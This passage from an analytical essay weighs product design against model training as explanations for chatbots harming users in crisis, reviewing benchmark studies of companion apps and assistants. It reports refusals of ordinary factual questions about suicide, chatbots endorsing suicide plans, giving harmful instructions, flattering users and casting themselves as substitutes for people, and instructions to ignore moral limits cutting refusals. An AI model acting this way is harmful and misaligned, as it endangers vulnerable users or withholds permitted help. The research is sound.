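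The update can't explain the whole problem either. Raine died two weeks before its release, so it couldn't have affected his conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that ChatGPT was still flattering people into the summer, and that most of the cases of delusion they list became public after the update was withdrawn. But a case that became public in June may have begun much earlier, so the timing of the reports is weaker evidence that the problem persisted than it seems. They also cite more convincing evidence, a July 2025 essay whose author could still easily get chatbots to encourage delusions.

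### Which explanations fit the Belgian case

Compliance, which instruction tuning is supposed to teach, cannot be the whole explanation for the crisis cases if the Belgian case is one of them. According to Chai's published description, the model behind Eliza, the chatbot in that case, had not gone through instruction tuning. People sometimes attribute the crisis cases to a general property of instruction-tuned models, and that may be true of ChatGPT.

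The story explanation fits much better. The man's messages to a model trained on fiction contained despair, religious hope and an offer of sacrifice, and the model continued in that vein. GPT-J's short memory would not have helped him, because the last 1,500 words of the conversation would already have been dark enough to shape its replies. Eliza never contradicted him, which also looks more like base models' tendency to rely on claims in a prompt than like giving in to pressure, although Yao and colleagues measured this tendency only on quiz questions.

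The approval explanation partly fits this case. Chai chose replies with a reward model, and Williams and colleagues cite its paper as an example of a company optimising for users' reactions. But Chai may not have been choosing replies this way for most of the six weeks, and the reward model mainly favoured replies that kept the conversation going. Telling a man that his family is dead would not flatter him, but he would probably reply, so the explanation here has to be about attention more than approval.

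Within the alignment account, the story explanation covers the most models, since every chatbot of this kind starts as a base model, but it explains the least about the training that frontier laboratories add afterwards. The approval explanation covers that training in much more depth, but whether it applies depends on the signal each company used.

### When newer models do better

Some language models now handle crises fairly well, which one would not expect if the failure were general. The primer *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes a RAND Corporation comparison of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answered questions about suicide. Their answers were largely consistent on questions that experts had rated as very high or very low in risk, but varied on those in between. Some of the faults were also refusals rather than compliance. Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide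 in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to recommend online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm and suicide, and that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in a test designed to provoke them. The company designed these tests itself, and a 52% fall may still leave many undesired responses if the original rate was high, but it would be odd to dismiss the results altogether.

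A defender of the alignment account can reply that training may be able to remove a general tendency, just as all children are born unable to read and most learn. If models fail by default and stop failing after the right training, then the explanation lies in training, as defenders of the account claim. This reply is sound, but it concedes much to the design account, because it implies that a company whose chatbot still fails could probably have done better.

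Yudkowsky and Soares take a harder line. They expect companies to get this particular problem mostly under control, but think the fixes will hide the symptom without removing the cause. Williams and colleagues provide some support for this worry, since adding safety data improved their model's test scores without making it much safer for vulnerable users. The claim risks becoming impossible to refute if every success is dismissed as a patch while failures still count as evidence for it. It can be tested only on crises that differ from those used in training, such as long conversations in which the user never mentions suicide. If a model also handled those well, it would be hard to argue that it had only been patched.

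Bosco Garcia and colleagues make the more modest claim that fine-tuning can reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because some patients will always be unlike anyone in the data. That is probably right, but it is also true of human psychiatrists, so the two should be compared by how often each makes mistakes. Although Garcia and colleagues attribute the fault to the model's architecture, they propose to address it through deployment, by releasing chatbots in stages, beginning with patients who have mild conditions and are under close supervision.

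### Predictions of the alignment account

If the alignment account is right, the same model should fail in similar ways in a companion app and in a general assistant. Changing the training signal should also change the failures, even if the persona, instructions and safeguards stay the same.

| Explanation | Where failures should be most common | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Models with no stable assistant persona, and long, dark conversations | A fresh conversation, or training that keeps the assistant persona in place |
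| Compliance | Instruction-tuned models, when the user insists or gives a new reason for a request | Training examples in which the good answer questions the request |
| Approval | Models trained on users' own reactions, with users who reward agreement | Ratings from people outside the conversation, or a signal that rewards getting help |

The approval explanation makes the most specific prediction. If one copy of a model is trained on users' ratings and another on the judgements of crisis counsellors, the two should differ most clearly with vulnerable users and might behave almost identically with everyone else. A test that averages over all users could therefore miss the difference.

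## Companion apps and general assistants tested on the same crises

Researchers can compare companion apps with general assistants without the companies' help by having a language model play a person in crisis and hold the same conversation with each product through its public website. If the design account is right, companion apps should do clearly worse, whereas if the alignment account is right, assistants should fail in similar ways. Three recent studies of products on the market are relevant, but only one tested both kinds of product on a suicidal crisis, and none tested Chai, the app in the Belgian case.

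### A suicidal crisis on six products

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called MIRROR-Eval. Most of the researchers work at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and one is at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. They tested Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants: xAI's Grok 4.3, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On Character.AI, they talked to three characters called Therapist, Best Friend and Bully Cheerleader.

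The six simulated users ranged from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. The researchers based them on known warning signs and on a Singaporean study of suicides. Each user appeared at two stages, ideation (thoughts of dying but no plan) and planning (a chosen means or time). Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, wrote their messages. For each user at each stage, the researchers ran ten 20-turn conversations on each product or character, for a total of 120 per product or character and 960 in all.

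OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then checked the transcripts for nine kinds of harmful act, such as endorsing a plan, presenting death as peaceful, shaming the user or claiming to be better company than people. A single reply could contain several such acts. The main measure was the share of conversations with at least five.

| Product | Type | Conversations with five or more harmful acts | Average harmful acts per conversation (rounded) |
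|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, Therapist | Companion app | 92.5% | 15 |
| Character.AI, Bully Cheerleader | Companion app | 86.7% | 17 |
| Character.AI, Best Friend | Companion app | 85.0% | 16 |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% | 12 |
| Replika | Companion app | 76.7% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% | 1 |

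On average, 85% of conversations on the companion apps reached five harmful acts, compared with 36% on the assistants, or 21% excluding Grok. For every simulated user at both stages, the companion apps committed at least 1.6 times as many harmful acts as the assistants.

The companion apps also offered much less help. At the planning stage, they referred the user to crisis support in 17.9% of conversations, compared with 96.7% for the assistants. In one Replika conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and the chatbot wished her a peaceful evening. On Character.AI, a content filter interrupted a man describing his plans, but only at turn 18, and the harmful replies resumed on the next turn.

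This is good evidence for the design account, and it supports Common Sense Media's guess that teenagers may be safer with a standard assistant. But the comparison covers only two companion apps and four assistants, so the 960 conversations provide less evidence about companion apps as a class than it might seem. One of the four assistants also does not fit the pattern.

The simulated users also limit what the test can show. A real person might log off after an insult or call the number the chatbot gave, while Gemma kept writing. A twenty-turn conversation is far shorter than the Belgian man's six weeks of conversation, so the test shows little about memory or attachment. The simulated users wrote in a mix of languages common in Singapore, including Singlish, a local variety of English. A chatbot could miss a warning because it reads Singlish badly, rather than because of its purpose or safety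 training.

Six experts checked Liao and colleagues' definitions of the harmful acts, but not GPT-5.4's labels on the transcripts. Only four of the six agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the most common harmful act on companion apps at the planning stage. The researchers revised their definitions afterwards. Without this category, the companion apps still average about 13 harmful acts per planning conversation, compared with one to three for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude.

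### Grok scores like a companion app

xAI offers Grok as a general assistant, and Liao and colleagues used its default mode. Grok still committed five or more harmful acts in 65% of conversations at the ideation stage and in all 60 at the planning stage.

GPT-5.4 rated Grok as fully recognising the danger in 85% of conversations, compared with 44% to 58% for the companion apps. Grok's failure is therefore hard to blame on an inability to recognise a crisis.

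A missing helpline message does not explain the failure either. The assistants together left out a referral in only eight of their 240 planning conversations, so Grok gave one in at least 52 of its 60. In one reply to the simulated 13-year-old, Grok listed crisis lines but also told her that she was allowed to wish she could vanish. Some counsellors might read that sentence as sympathy, but GPT-5.4 classified it as endorsing a harmful belief.

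Grok's total of harmful acts matches Replika's, but the total gives every act the same weight, which makes Grok look more like the companion apps than it was. The most serious acts are presenting death as attractive, helping with a plan and giving harmful instructions. At the planning stage, Grok committed about 1.3 of these per conversation and the companion apps about 4.6. Grok presented itself as a substitute for other people five times per planning conversation, more than any companion app. It told the simulated widow that she could come back and talk at three in the morning, and that it would be there.

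Even so, Grok's results count against the version of the design account that blames a product's purpose. Companies offer all four assistants for roughly the same purpose, yet the share of conversations with five or more harmful acts ranged from 10.0% to 82.5%. Among the companion apps and characters, that share varied by only about 16 points. Something other than the stated purpose, possibly hidden instructions or training, must explain the difference between Grok and Claude.

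Proponents of the alignment account can cite Grok as a frontier model that fails without a romantic persona. But Claude and GPT-5.5 did far better in the same crises, which counts against the view that all language models fail to a similar degree.

### Three characters on one model

Character.AI ran all three characters on its default model, so Liao and colleagues changed only the persona. This comparison is the closest their study comes to a controlled experiment.

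The persona made little difference to how often conversations went badly. The share that did ranged from 85.0% to 92.5%, and the Therapist had the highest. With 120 conversations per persona, a difference of that size could be chance. At the planning stage, the Best Friend averaged 21 harmful acts per conversation and the Bully Cheerleader averaged 20.

The persona made more difference to the kind of harm. At the ideation stage, the Bully Cheerleader shamed the user 4.6 times per conversation, while the Best Friend almost never did. At the planning stage, the Best Friend was the worst of the three for agreeing with the user's hopeless beliefs, helping the plan along and giving harmful instructions. A persona's name could also mislead the user. When a simulated 42-year-old man first mentioned thoughts of dying, the Therapist mocked him for drinking and told him his wife was disappointed.

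De Ketelaere blamed Chai's personality settings. On this evidence, though, banning hostile characters would have made Character.AI only a little safer, because the friendly character was about as dangerous. Those who blame product design can reply that all three characters shared the app's purpose, filters and hidden instructions, any of which could be the cause. The measure could also show little difference between characters, since nearly every conversation passed five harmful acts. A better test would have run a plain assistant persona on the same model, but Liao and colleagues did not try one.

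### Failures in the two safest assistants

GPT-5.5 committed at least one harmful act in 48.3% of its conversations, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 46.7%. Liao and colleagues call these failures isolated miscalibrations, though rates of nearly half sound like strong support for the alignment account, which predicts that even carefully trained assistants will keep failing.

The figure depends heavily on the judge. Suppose GPT-5.4 wrongly marks a share q of harmless replies, at random. The chance that a flawless conversation of 20 turns contains at least one marked reply is

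1 − (1 − q)²⁰.

With q at 3%, this is about 46%. A judge that is right about 97% of harmless replies could therefore produce nearly the whole result by mistake. It would almost never wrongly mark five replies in one conversation by chance, so random errors affect the main measure much less. Consistent errors, such as mistaking sympathy for agreement, could still affect both measures.

*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) provides some evidence on how often GPT-5.4 makes such mistakes. It tested 20 models on judging 2,123 real Replika conversations that users posted on Reddit. GPT-5.4 agreed with the final labels 83% of the time, but it called 26% of the harmless conversations harmful. Self-harm and suicide was one of the hardest categories. For 17 of the 20 models, at least a fifth of the conversations they put in that category belonged elsewhere. The study used a different prompt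 and different categories from MIRROR-Eval, so its error rates don't apply directly to MIRROR-Eval. One person assigned the labels and revised them after seeing the models' answers, which may have made the models look more accurate than they were.

Even allowing for errors by the judge, GPT-5.4, some of these failures should be taken seriously. In about three quarters of its harmful acts, GPT-5.5 presented itself as better than human company or belittled the people around the user. People usually associate this fault with companion apps, but GPT-5.5 had no companion persona. GPT-5.4 recorded no case in which GPT-5.5 gave harmful instructions or made death sound attractive. Claude had fewer harmful acts in total, but GPT-5.4 recorded about seven cases of harmful instructions in Claude's 60 planning conversations, so Claude may not be the safer of the two if they are judged by their worst replies.

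The products also responded differently as the danger became more explicit. The share of GPT-5.5's conversations with five or more harmful acts fell from 23.3% at the ideation stage to 10.0% at the planning stage, and Gemini's share fell too. Grok's rose, and Replika's average went from 6 harmful acts per conversation to 18. A model that only continued the story would probably get worse as the story darkened, as Grok and Replika did. GPT-5.5 and Gemini seem to have a safer response that an explicit plan triggers more reliably than a vague remark does.

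That pattern modestly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect companies to fix the visible problem without removing its cause. If training had taught GPT-5.5 to care about the user in general, one might expect it to do as well when the user only hints at danger as when the danger is explicit. But Liao and colleagues warn that the simulated user or the judge may also have behaved differently once the danger became explicit. And even at the ideation stage, more than three quarters of GPT-5.5's conversations stayed below five harmful acts.

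### Harmful questions on sixteen character platforms

In a larger comparison with a different focus, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) put 5,000 questions to characters on 16 platforms, including Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie. They presented the paper, *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, at NDSS, a computer-security conference, in February 2026. (This is Yiluo Wei, not the Wei who measured sycophancy in Google's models.)

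On each platform, the researchers divided the full set of questions among 100 popular characters, then again among 100 others, so every question got two answers. They also put the questions to ten general models. An automated judge rated 65.1% of the platforms' answers unsafe, compared with 17.7% of the general models' answers. The safest platform, LoveScape, gave unsafe answers about 39% of the time, while the rate for every general model was below 25%. The judge's ratings matched the researchers' own labels on 85% of 500 answers, so errors of that size are unlikely to account for the gap.

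The questions covered 16 categories of harm, including fraud, security threats and false beliefs, but none specifically about suicide or self-harm. Each question started a new chat. Whether a character explains how to commit fraud may not predict how well it responds to a grieving user. Wei and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the unsafe answers may have been what users wanted, since fiction often includes villains.

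One of the ten general models was Mistral 7B, an open model only slightly larger than GPT-J, the model behind the Belgian man's chatbot. It too gave far fewer unsafe answers than any of the platforms. Having few parameters therefore does not by itself make a chatbot this unsafe, so GPT-J's size alone does not explain the Belgian case.

Wei and colleagues also found larger differences between characters than MIRROR-Eval did. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and humble or optimistic ones about 10 points less often. Choosing a kinder persona might therefore help, but these are correlations, because the researchers did not take one character and change only its personality. The gap between the platforms and the general models was 47 points, about twice the gap between these two groups of characters.

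Popular characters were less safe than others on 13 of the 16 platforms, and on eight of these the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. If so, the incentives that the Center for Humane Technology blames would affect the whole market. But popular characters may instead be less safe because more of them are villains or lovers, and the researchers did not test whether making a character safer drives users away.

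The study supports the design account in the same limited way as MIRROR-Eval does. Wei and colleagues think that fine-tuning for role play may have weakened the models' safety training, or that playing a character may bypass it. Their comparison of characters on finished platforms with models that had no persona cannot show whether the model or the product is at fault.

### When support becomes harmful

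*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) looked more closely at how companion apps respond to users in trouble. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write messages from nine simulated users, who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or belonged to the incel community of men who resent women for rejecting them.

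Each simulated user first spent 40 exchanges getting to know Replika, which was set to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend, because a new account may not behave like one with a long history. The researchers then ran scenarios of up to 15 turns on subjects such as self-harm, drinking and withdrawal from friends. GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. When the researchers repeated the procedure on Character.AI, the figure was 35.7%. GPT-5's labels matched human labels on about 87% of a sample of Replika's replies.

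Replika was hardly ever hostile. About 91% of its replies supported the user or mirrored what the user had said, and most of these were harmless. But when simulated users said they intended to do something dangerous and Replika responded with support or mirroring, GPT-5 judged 71.8% of the replies harmful. One simulated user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to help her keep to the plan.

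Replika changed the subject or set a limit in only 79 replies, and GPT-5 labelled one of them harmful. Part of the contrast with its supportive replies comes from the labels, because a reply that approves of a dangerous plan is both supportive and harmful almost by definition. Replika seldom did anything except agree, even in scenarios the researchers had chosen because they were dangerous, and that result is more informative than the contrast.

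The compliance and approval explanations would lead us to expect this kind of agreement, but a company that wanted an affectionate partner might also ask for it. Juneja and Lomidze tested no general assistant, so their results cannot show whether Replika agreed more than ChatGPT would have. Their proposed remedies also address both product design and the language model. They want companions to express concern and disagreement more often, and they suggest using their harm labels as a training signal.

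Their results on suicide are hard to reconcile with MIRROR-Eval. In the scenario where a depressed user had active thoughts of suicide, GPT-5 rated none of Replika's replies as harmful, but in MIRROR-Eval Replika did very badly once the user had a plan. The worst scenario for depressed users was withdrawal, where nearly half the replies were harmful and Replika told one user, "You don't need anyone else."

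Several things could explain the difference. The scenario about active suicidal thoughts produced only about 32 replies, while MIRROR-Eval had 60 planning conversations of 20 turns each. The two judges used different definitions of harm. Replika may also have changed between the studies, since companion apps update their models without announcing it. A single test can therefore make a companion app's handling of suicide look much better or worse than it is.

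### Separating the product from the model

Liao and colleagues call the harm on companion apps "structural and crisis-agnostic", which suggests that it is built into the products and depends little on the user's state. But in their own data, Replika's harmful acts tripled between the ideation and planning stages, which fits poorly with "crisis-agnostic". They also write in their introduction that product design, not the base model, shapes how these apps behave. One of the two studies they cite for this, by Wei and colleagues, did not separate the effects of product design from those of the base model.

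When they discuss their results they are more careful. They say that their data cannot determine whether the failures come from hidden instructions, training, product design or other controls. That is the right conclusion, and a little algebra shows what is missing. Let H(p, m) be the share of conversations with five or more harmful acts when product p runs on model m. Write R for Replika and C for Claude's own app. The difference between them can be split into two parts:

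H(R, m_R) − H(C, m_C) = [H(R, m_R) − H(C, m_R)] + [H(C, m_R) − H(C, m_C)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the product while keeping Replika's model, and the second is the effect of changing the model while keeping Claude's product. MIRROR-Eval gives the left side as 76.7% − 10.0%, or 66.7 percentage points. Both brackets depend on H(C, m_R), the result for Replika's model with Claude's instructions and safeguards, which nobody has measured.

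If that figure were 70%, the product would explain about 7 of the 66.7 points and the model 60. If it were 15%, the product would explain about 62 points and the model 5. MIRROR-Eval is equally compatible with both, so the gap between Replika and Claude can be cited in support of either the design account or the alignment account. Putting Claude's model into Replika would be another way to split the gap, and it might give a different answer if a companion persona affects some models more than others.

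None of the three studies tested the approval explanation's prediction that vulnerable users will fare worse than others. In MIRROR-Eval, for example, every simulated user was in crisis, so there was no comparison group.

Outsiders cannot measure H(C, m_R) because they have no access to the model Replika was running. Replika's maker could measure it by giving that model an assistant's instructions and safeguards and repeating the same 120 conversations.

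## What changes when only the training or the size of the model changes

Outsiders can't access Replika's model, but they can run many other models directly, without an app, and retrain those whose parameters are public. This lets them test how a model's size or training affects its replies while keeping the product fixed, or nearly so. Some people discount the Belgian case because GPT-J was small, so the effect of size matters here.

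### Five models and the same crisis messages

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal et al., 2025) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public mental-health datasets. Each model answered every message three times, with no instructions and no earlier conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sorted the messages by type of crisis and scored every answer from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and academics with lived experience of mental illness.

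| Model | Suicidal thoughts: harmful answers | Suicidal thoughts: score of 2.3 or lower | Self-harm: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 0.35% | 1.23% | 1.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.96% | 1.67% | 1.92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14% | 2.72% | 2.88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.19% | 3.95% | 4.80% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 6.40% | 9.39% | 17.51% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, did best. On messages about suicidal thoughts, it gave 4 harmful answers out of 1,140, while Grok 4 Fast gave 73. GPT-4o mini scored all the answers, including its own, but its own had the lowest average score of the five models, so bias in its own favour is not an obvious worry. Its scores were within one point of the human raters' scores 84% of the time, compared with 95% between two human raters.

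Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that safety training and engineering matter more than scale. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but don't test it, because the five models come from four companies and differ in almost every way. The closest to a controlled comparison is between the two small OpenAI models, released about a year apart. The newer one gave fewer harmful answers, which could be due to more safety training, a better understanding of people, or both.

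A user told GPT-4o mini that they had drafted their farewell letter and asked what else they needed to do before they were gone. The model replied with a checklist for leaving a job, although it had labelled the same message as suicidal when classifying messages. It was able to recognize the danger but missed it when its task was simply to reply.

Grok 4 Fast's harmful answers are even harder to attribute to limited capability, because many opened with a warning or a suggestion to contact a professional and then gave detailed instructions. Liao and colleagues, who built MIRROR-Eval, also found that harmful replies from deployed products remained common after the chatbot had recognised the crisis.

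### Long conversations based on real cases

Sending a model a single message does not closely reproduce six weeks of conversation on Chai. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* by starting from 18 reported cases, including those of the Belgian man and Juliana Peralta. They used GPT-5 to turn the cases into 2,160 scenarios, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. GPT-5 also wrote each user's messages in advance, showing a crisis that worsened in stages. Four models then replied without any written instructions, and GPT-5 mini judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

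| Model | Replies that improved matters, average | First stage | Fourth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.7% | 76.4% | 93.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.2% | 44.3% | 67.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8% | 35.9% | 48.5% |
| Euryale 70B | 25.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |

Euryale, which is widely used for companions and role play, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that a member of the public fine-tuned. It has 70 billion parameters, more than twice as many as Gemma, but did less than half as well. In the suicide scenarios, 58.7% of its replies made matters worse.

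The last two columns are more interesting than the average. The three general models improved as the crisis became more explicit, much as GPT-5.5 and Gemini did in MIRROR-Eval, whereas Euryale hardly changed. Perhaps it had lost the safer response that open danger triggers in the others, or never had it. (The suicide scenarios had only three stages, so the fourth column leaves them out for every model.)

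Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not test the Llama 3.3 model that Euryale came from, so their results don't show whether the role-play fine-tuning made Euryale do badly. Llama 4 Maverick, which is also from Meta and has no role-play fine-tuning, did badly too.

The method has other weaknesses. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages in advance, so a simulated user kept getting worse however good the replies were. The judge saw a description of the scenario that included the expected bad outcome, but did not see the earlier conversation, and this may have made it harsh. GPT-5 also came first in a test where OpenAI's models wrote the questions and graded the answers, though this does not affect the gap between Gemma and Euryale.

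### GPT-J and the small models of 2025

Size alone is a poor predictor of harm, since a small model can evidently do well on crisis messages and a fairly large one can do badly in crisis conversations. But this is limited evidence about the Belgian case, because GPT-5 nano and Gemma are years newer than GPT-J, were trained on different data, and received the instruction tuning and safety training that Chai's model lacked.

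The model's limited ability may still have contributed to what Eliza wrote. But a more capable model might have continued a dark romance more convincingly, so it could have either helped or hurt the man.

To measure the effect of size, a developer would have to train several sizes of one model on the same texts, give them the same later training and test them on the same crises. None of the studies here did that. However, extra size did not prevent harmful behavior in the 27-billion-parameter model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' approval.

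### Training models to play characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, made the before-and-after comparison that is missing for Euryale. They fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 8B, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, to play characters from films, books and real life, then measured how often each copy refused harmful requests.

Before the fine-tuning, the model refused 95.1% of requests, averaged over three standard sets. Afterwards, the average for ten characters was 83.3% with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. It was 73.0% when the researchers retrained all the parameters. Full retraining did not always reduce refusals more than LoRA did. Google's Gemma 2 fell from 98.1% to 85.7% with LoRA, but only to 91.4% with full retraining.

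The character made a large difference. The copy trained to play Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, while the copy trained to play Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. But in MIRROR-Eval, changing the character on Character.AI barely altered how often conversations went badly. The measures differ, so the two results may not conflict. A character may also affect a model's behavior more when the model learns it in training than when it is only given a short description.

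These experiments isolate a change in training unusually well, but they measure refusal rates, which are further removed from the crisis cases. A chatbot that told a suicidal user it could not help would get a perfect refusal score. GPT-4o mini often did roughly that in the test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, where such stock replies typically got a middling 3 out of 5. Refusal rates also don't capture cases where a chatbot agrees with a user's despair when the user hasn't asked for anything.

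Zhao and colleagues also came close to testing the persona separately from the training. They gave the original Llama model a character through written instructions alone and reported that it played the part somewhat better, but they did not report a refusal rate for that version. They did report one for a version whose instructions also told it to be dishonest and to ignore moral and legal limits. On one of the three sets of requests, its refusals fell from 91.4% to 63.3%, below the 69.3% measured after full role-play training. Instructions can therefore reduce refusals as much as training does, at least when they tell the model to ignore such limits.

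Role-play training need not cost so much safety. For each training example, with prompt x and reply y, the researchers compared three versions of the model: the original (π₀), one whose instructions gave it the character (π_role), and the one with the added instructions to ignore moral limits (π_unsafe). They computed two scores:

s_role = log [π_role(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

s_unsafe = log [π_unsafe(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

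The researchers treated an example as risky if s_unsafe was higher, meaning the reply suited the immoral version more than the character. The model learned the character from all the examples, but on the risky ones training also penalised it for moving away from the original model's probabilities.

With this penalty and full retraining, Llama refused 87.1% of harmful requests instead of 73.0%. Its role-play score stayed about the same, though that score only measures overlap with reference answers and may miss a duller performance. A company that sells characters could therefore keep much of a model's safety training. This supports blaming product design, even though the damage and the repair both happen in training.

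### Training for warmth

Most companion apps aim to offer a kind friend. The experiments in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) trained models toward a similar aim. The researchers' instructions for making a reply warmer were to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping all the facts the same and changing the length little. Training for warmth made the models less reliable and more sycophantic.

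Those instructions did not include agreeing with false beliefs. If the rewritten replies followed them, the models became sycophantic as a side effect of learning a tone. This is a problem for the version of the design account that traces harm to a company's choice of goal, because wanting a chatbot to be kind is an innocent goal. It fits the alignment account's claim that training can produce dispositions nobody asked for.

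Companion apps could have this problem even if they never train for engagement. But general unreliability and sycophancy are only indirect evidence about crises, and a good reply to a suicidal person includes some warmth. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues required compassion for their top score and criticised DeepSeek-V3.2 as emotionally muted, though its answers were seldom harmful.

### Ten models in the same companion roles

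*CompanionSafe* (Xinyang Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in the same companion roles. (Liao's group is not the one behind MIRROR-Eval.) The researchers wrote 1,300 combinations of a simulated user, a companion suited to that user and a situation. Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and tried to elicit one particular kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. The companion models were not told about the test. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the conversations, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human judges.

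The share of seven-turn conversations with harmful behaviour ranged from 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The design account's riskier prediction was that different models would behave alike in the same product, and here they did not. Its defenders can answer that a character description is only a small part of a product. The study did not run the ten models as plain assistants, so it cannot show whether changing the product would have mattered more than changing the model.

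GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also in the test of single messages, where, with no companion role, each gave harmful answers to about 0.5% of all the messages. As companions, they behaved harmfully in 16.9% and 12.0% of one-turn conversations. This difference can't be attributed to the companion role alone, because the simulated user in *CompanionSafe* was trying to provoke a failure, and the failures counted included some, such as infidelity, that the other study did not count.

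Qwen3-32B is also the model that drifted from its assistant persona in *The Assistant Axis*, where it told an increasingly isolated user "I will be with you forever", much as Eliza had told the Belgian man. Its replies improved once the researchers corrected the drift, so at least part of what goes wrong depends on which character a trained model is playing, and both the product and the conversation can influence that.

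Training for general safety does not seem to cover relationships very well. Among the five safest models, the rate of harmful behaviour was 9.5% in the four categories about relationships (disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity) and 6.4% in the other nine. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best overall record but failed 27% of the infidelity tests.

Xinyang Liao and colleagues emphasise that longer conversations were worse. On average, 9.8% of one-turn conversations contained harmful behaviour, compared with 28.1% of seven-turn ones. In 83.6% of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, the first harmful reply came after the first turn. This sounds like the gradual darkening that the story explanation predicts, but a chatbot with seven turns also has seven chances to fail. Suppose the risk at every turn is the same, r. To match the seven-turn result,

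1 − (1 − r)⁷ = 0.281,

which gives r ≈ 4.6%. About 16% of the failures would then begin at the first turn and 84% later, which is almost exactly what the researchers found.

If the risk were the same at every turn, 53% of the failures would begin after the third turn. The actual figure was 44%, so the risk per turn seems to have fallen later on. Some of that fall is probably misleading, because the weakest models fail early, leaving mostly sturdier ones in the later turns. The averages are good evidence that a test of first replies misses most failures, but they are not evidence of drift.

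### A chatbot built for mental health

Training a model for mental-health support might improve it. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Ash, a chatbot built for that purpose, with six general models. The comparison favoured Ash, but four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, the company that makes it, so the result needs independent confirmation.

On prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of Ash's answers were potentially harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for the general models. On the suicide and self-harm prompts, Ash's rate was 0.4%, but adding "This is for a presentation" raised it to 10.0%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's 10.5%. All seven systems did almost perfectly on two other tests, including one in which a user tries over several turns to get information about methods.

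Some of Ash's safety also came from not answering. In a set of 30 questions about suicide, it directly answered about 5% of those that clinicians rated as very low risk, while the three GPT-5 models it was compared with directly answered all of them. Someone who wants a plain fact about suicide may be worse off with Ash, and a test that counts only harmful answers would not measure this.

The comparison does not show which part of Ash accounts for its better results. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate the contribution of product-level safeguards in either Ash or the general models. The general models might have done better with a therapist's instructions and a dedicated safety policy.

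The company's audit of 20,000 real conversations is more useful here. Ash uses one model to write replies and a separate classifier to detect suicide risk and self-injury. Clinicians confirmed 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a risk. In 77 of them, the model had still pointed the user to crisis resources. Those referrals came from the model's own behaviour, although the company's instructions may have influenced that behaviour.

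The researchers also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations. Six involved suicide or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. From this they estimate that at most 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed crisis. The chance that Ash misses a given crisis is much less certain. Even if it failed in 39% of crises, it would still have a 5% chance of getting all six right (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

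### One model in four versions

An experiment that separates the effects of training from those of the product needs two copies of one model, each run as both a plain assistant and an affectionate companion. Both copies start with the same instruction tuning. One is then optimised for engagement, for example with a reward for replies that keep a simulated user writing. The other is trained further on ordinary good answers, so that both copies get equal amounts of training. All four versions run without filters or crisis messages and go through identical long conversations with simulated users.

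Let h be the share of conversations that go badly, I the instruction-tuned copy of the model, and E the copy optimised for engagement. The invented figures below show four possible results of such an experiment.

| Possible result | I as assistant | I as companion | E as assistant | E as companion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only training matters | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Only the product matters | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
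| Both matter and simply add up | 10% | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Each makes the other worse | 10% | 15% | 15% | 50% |

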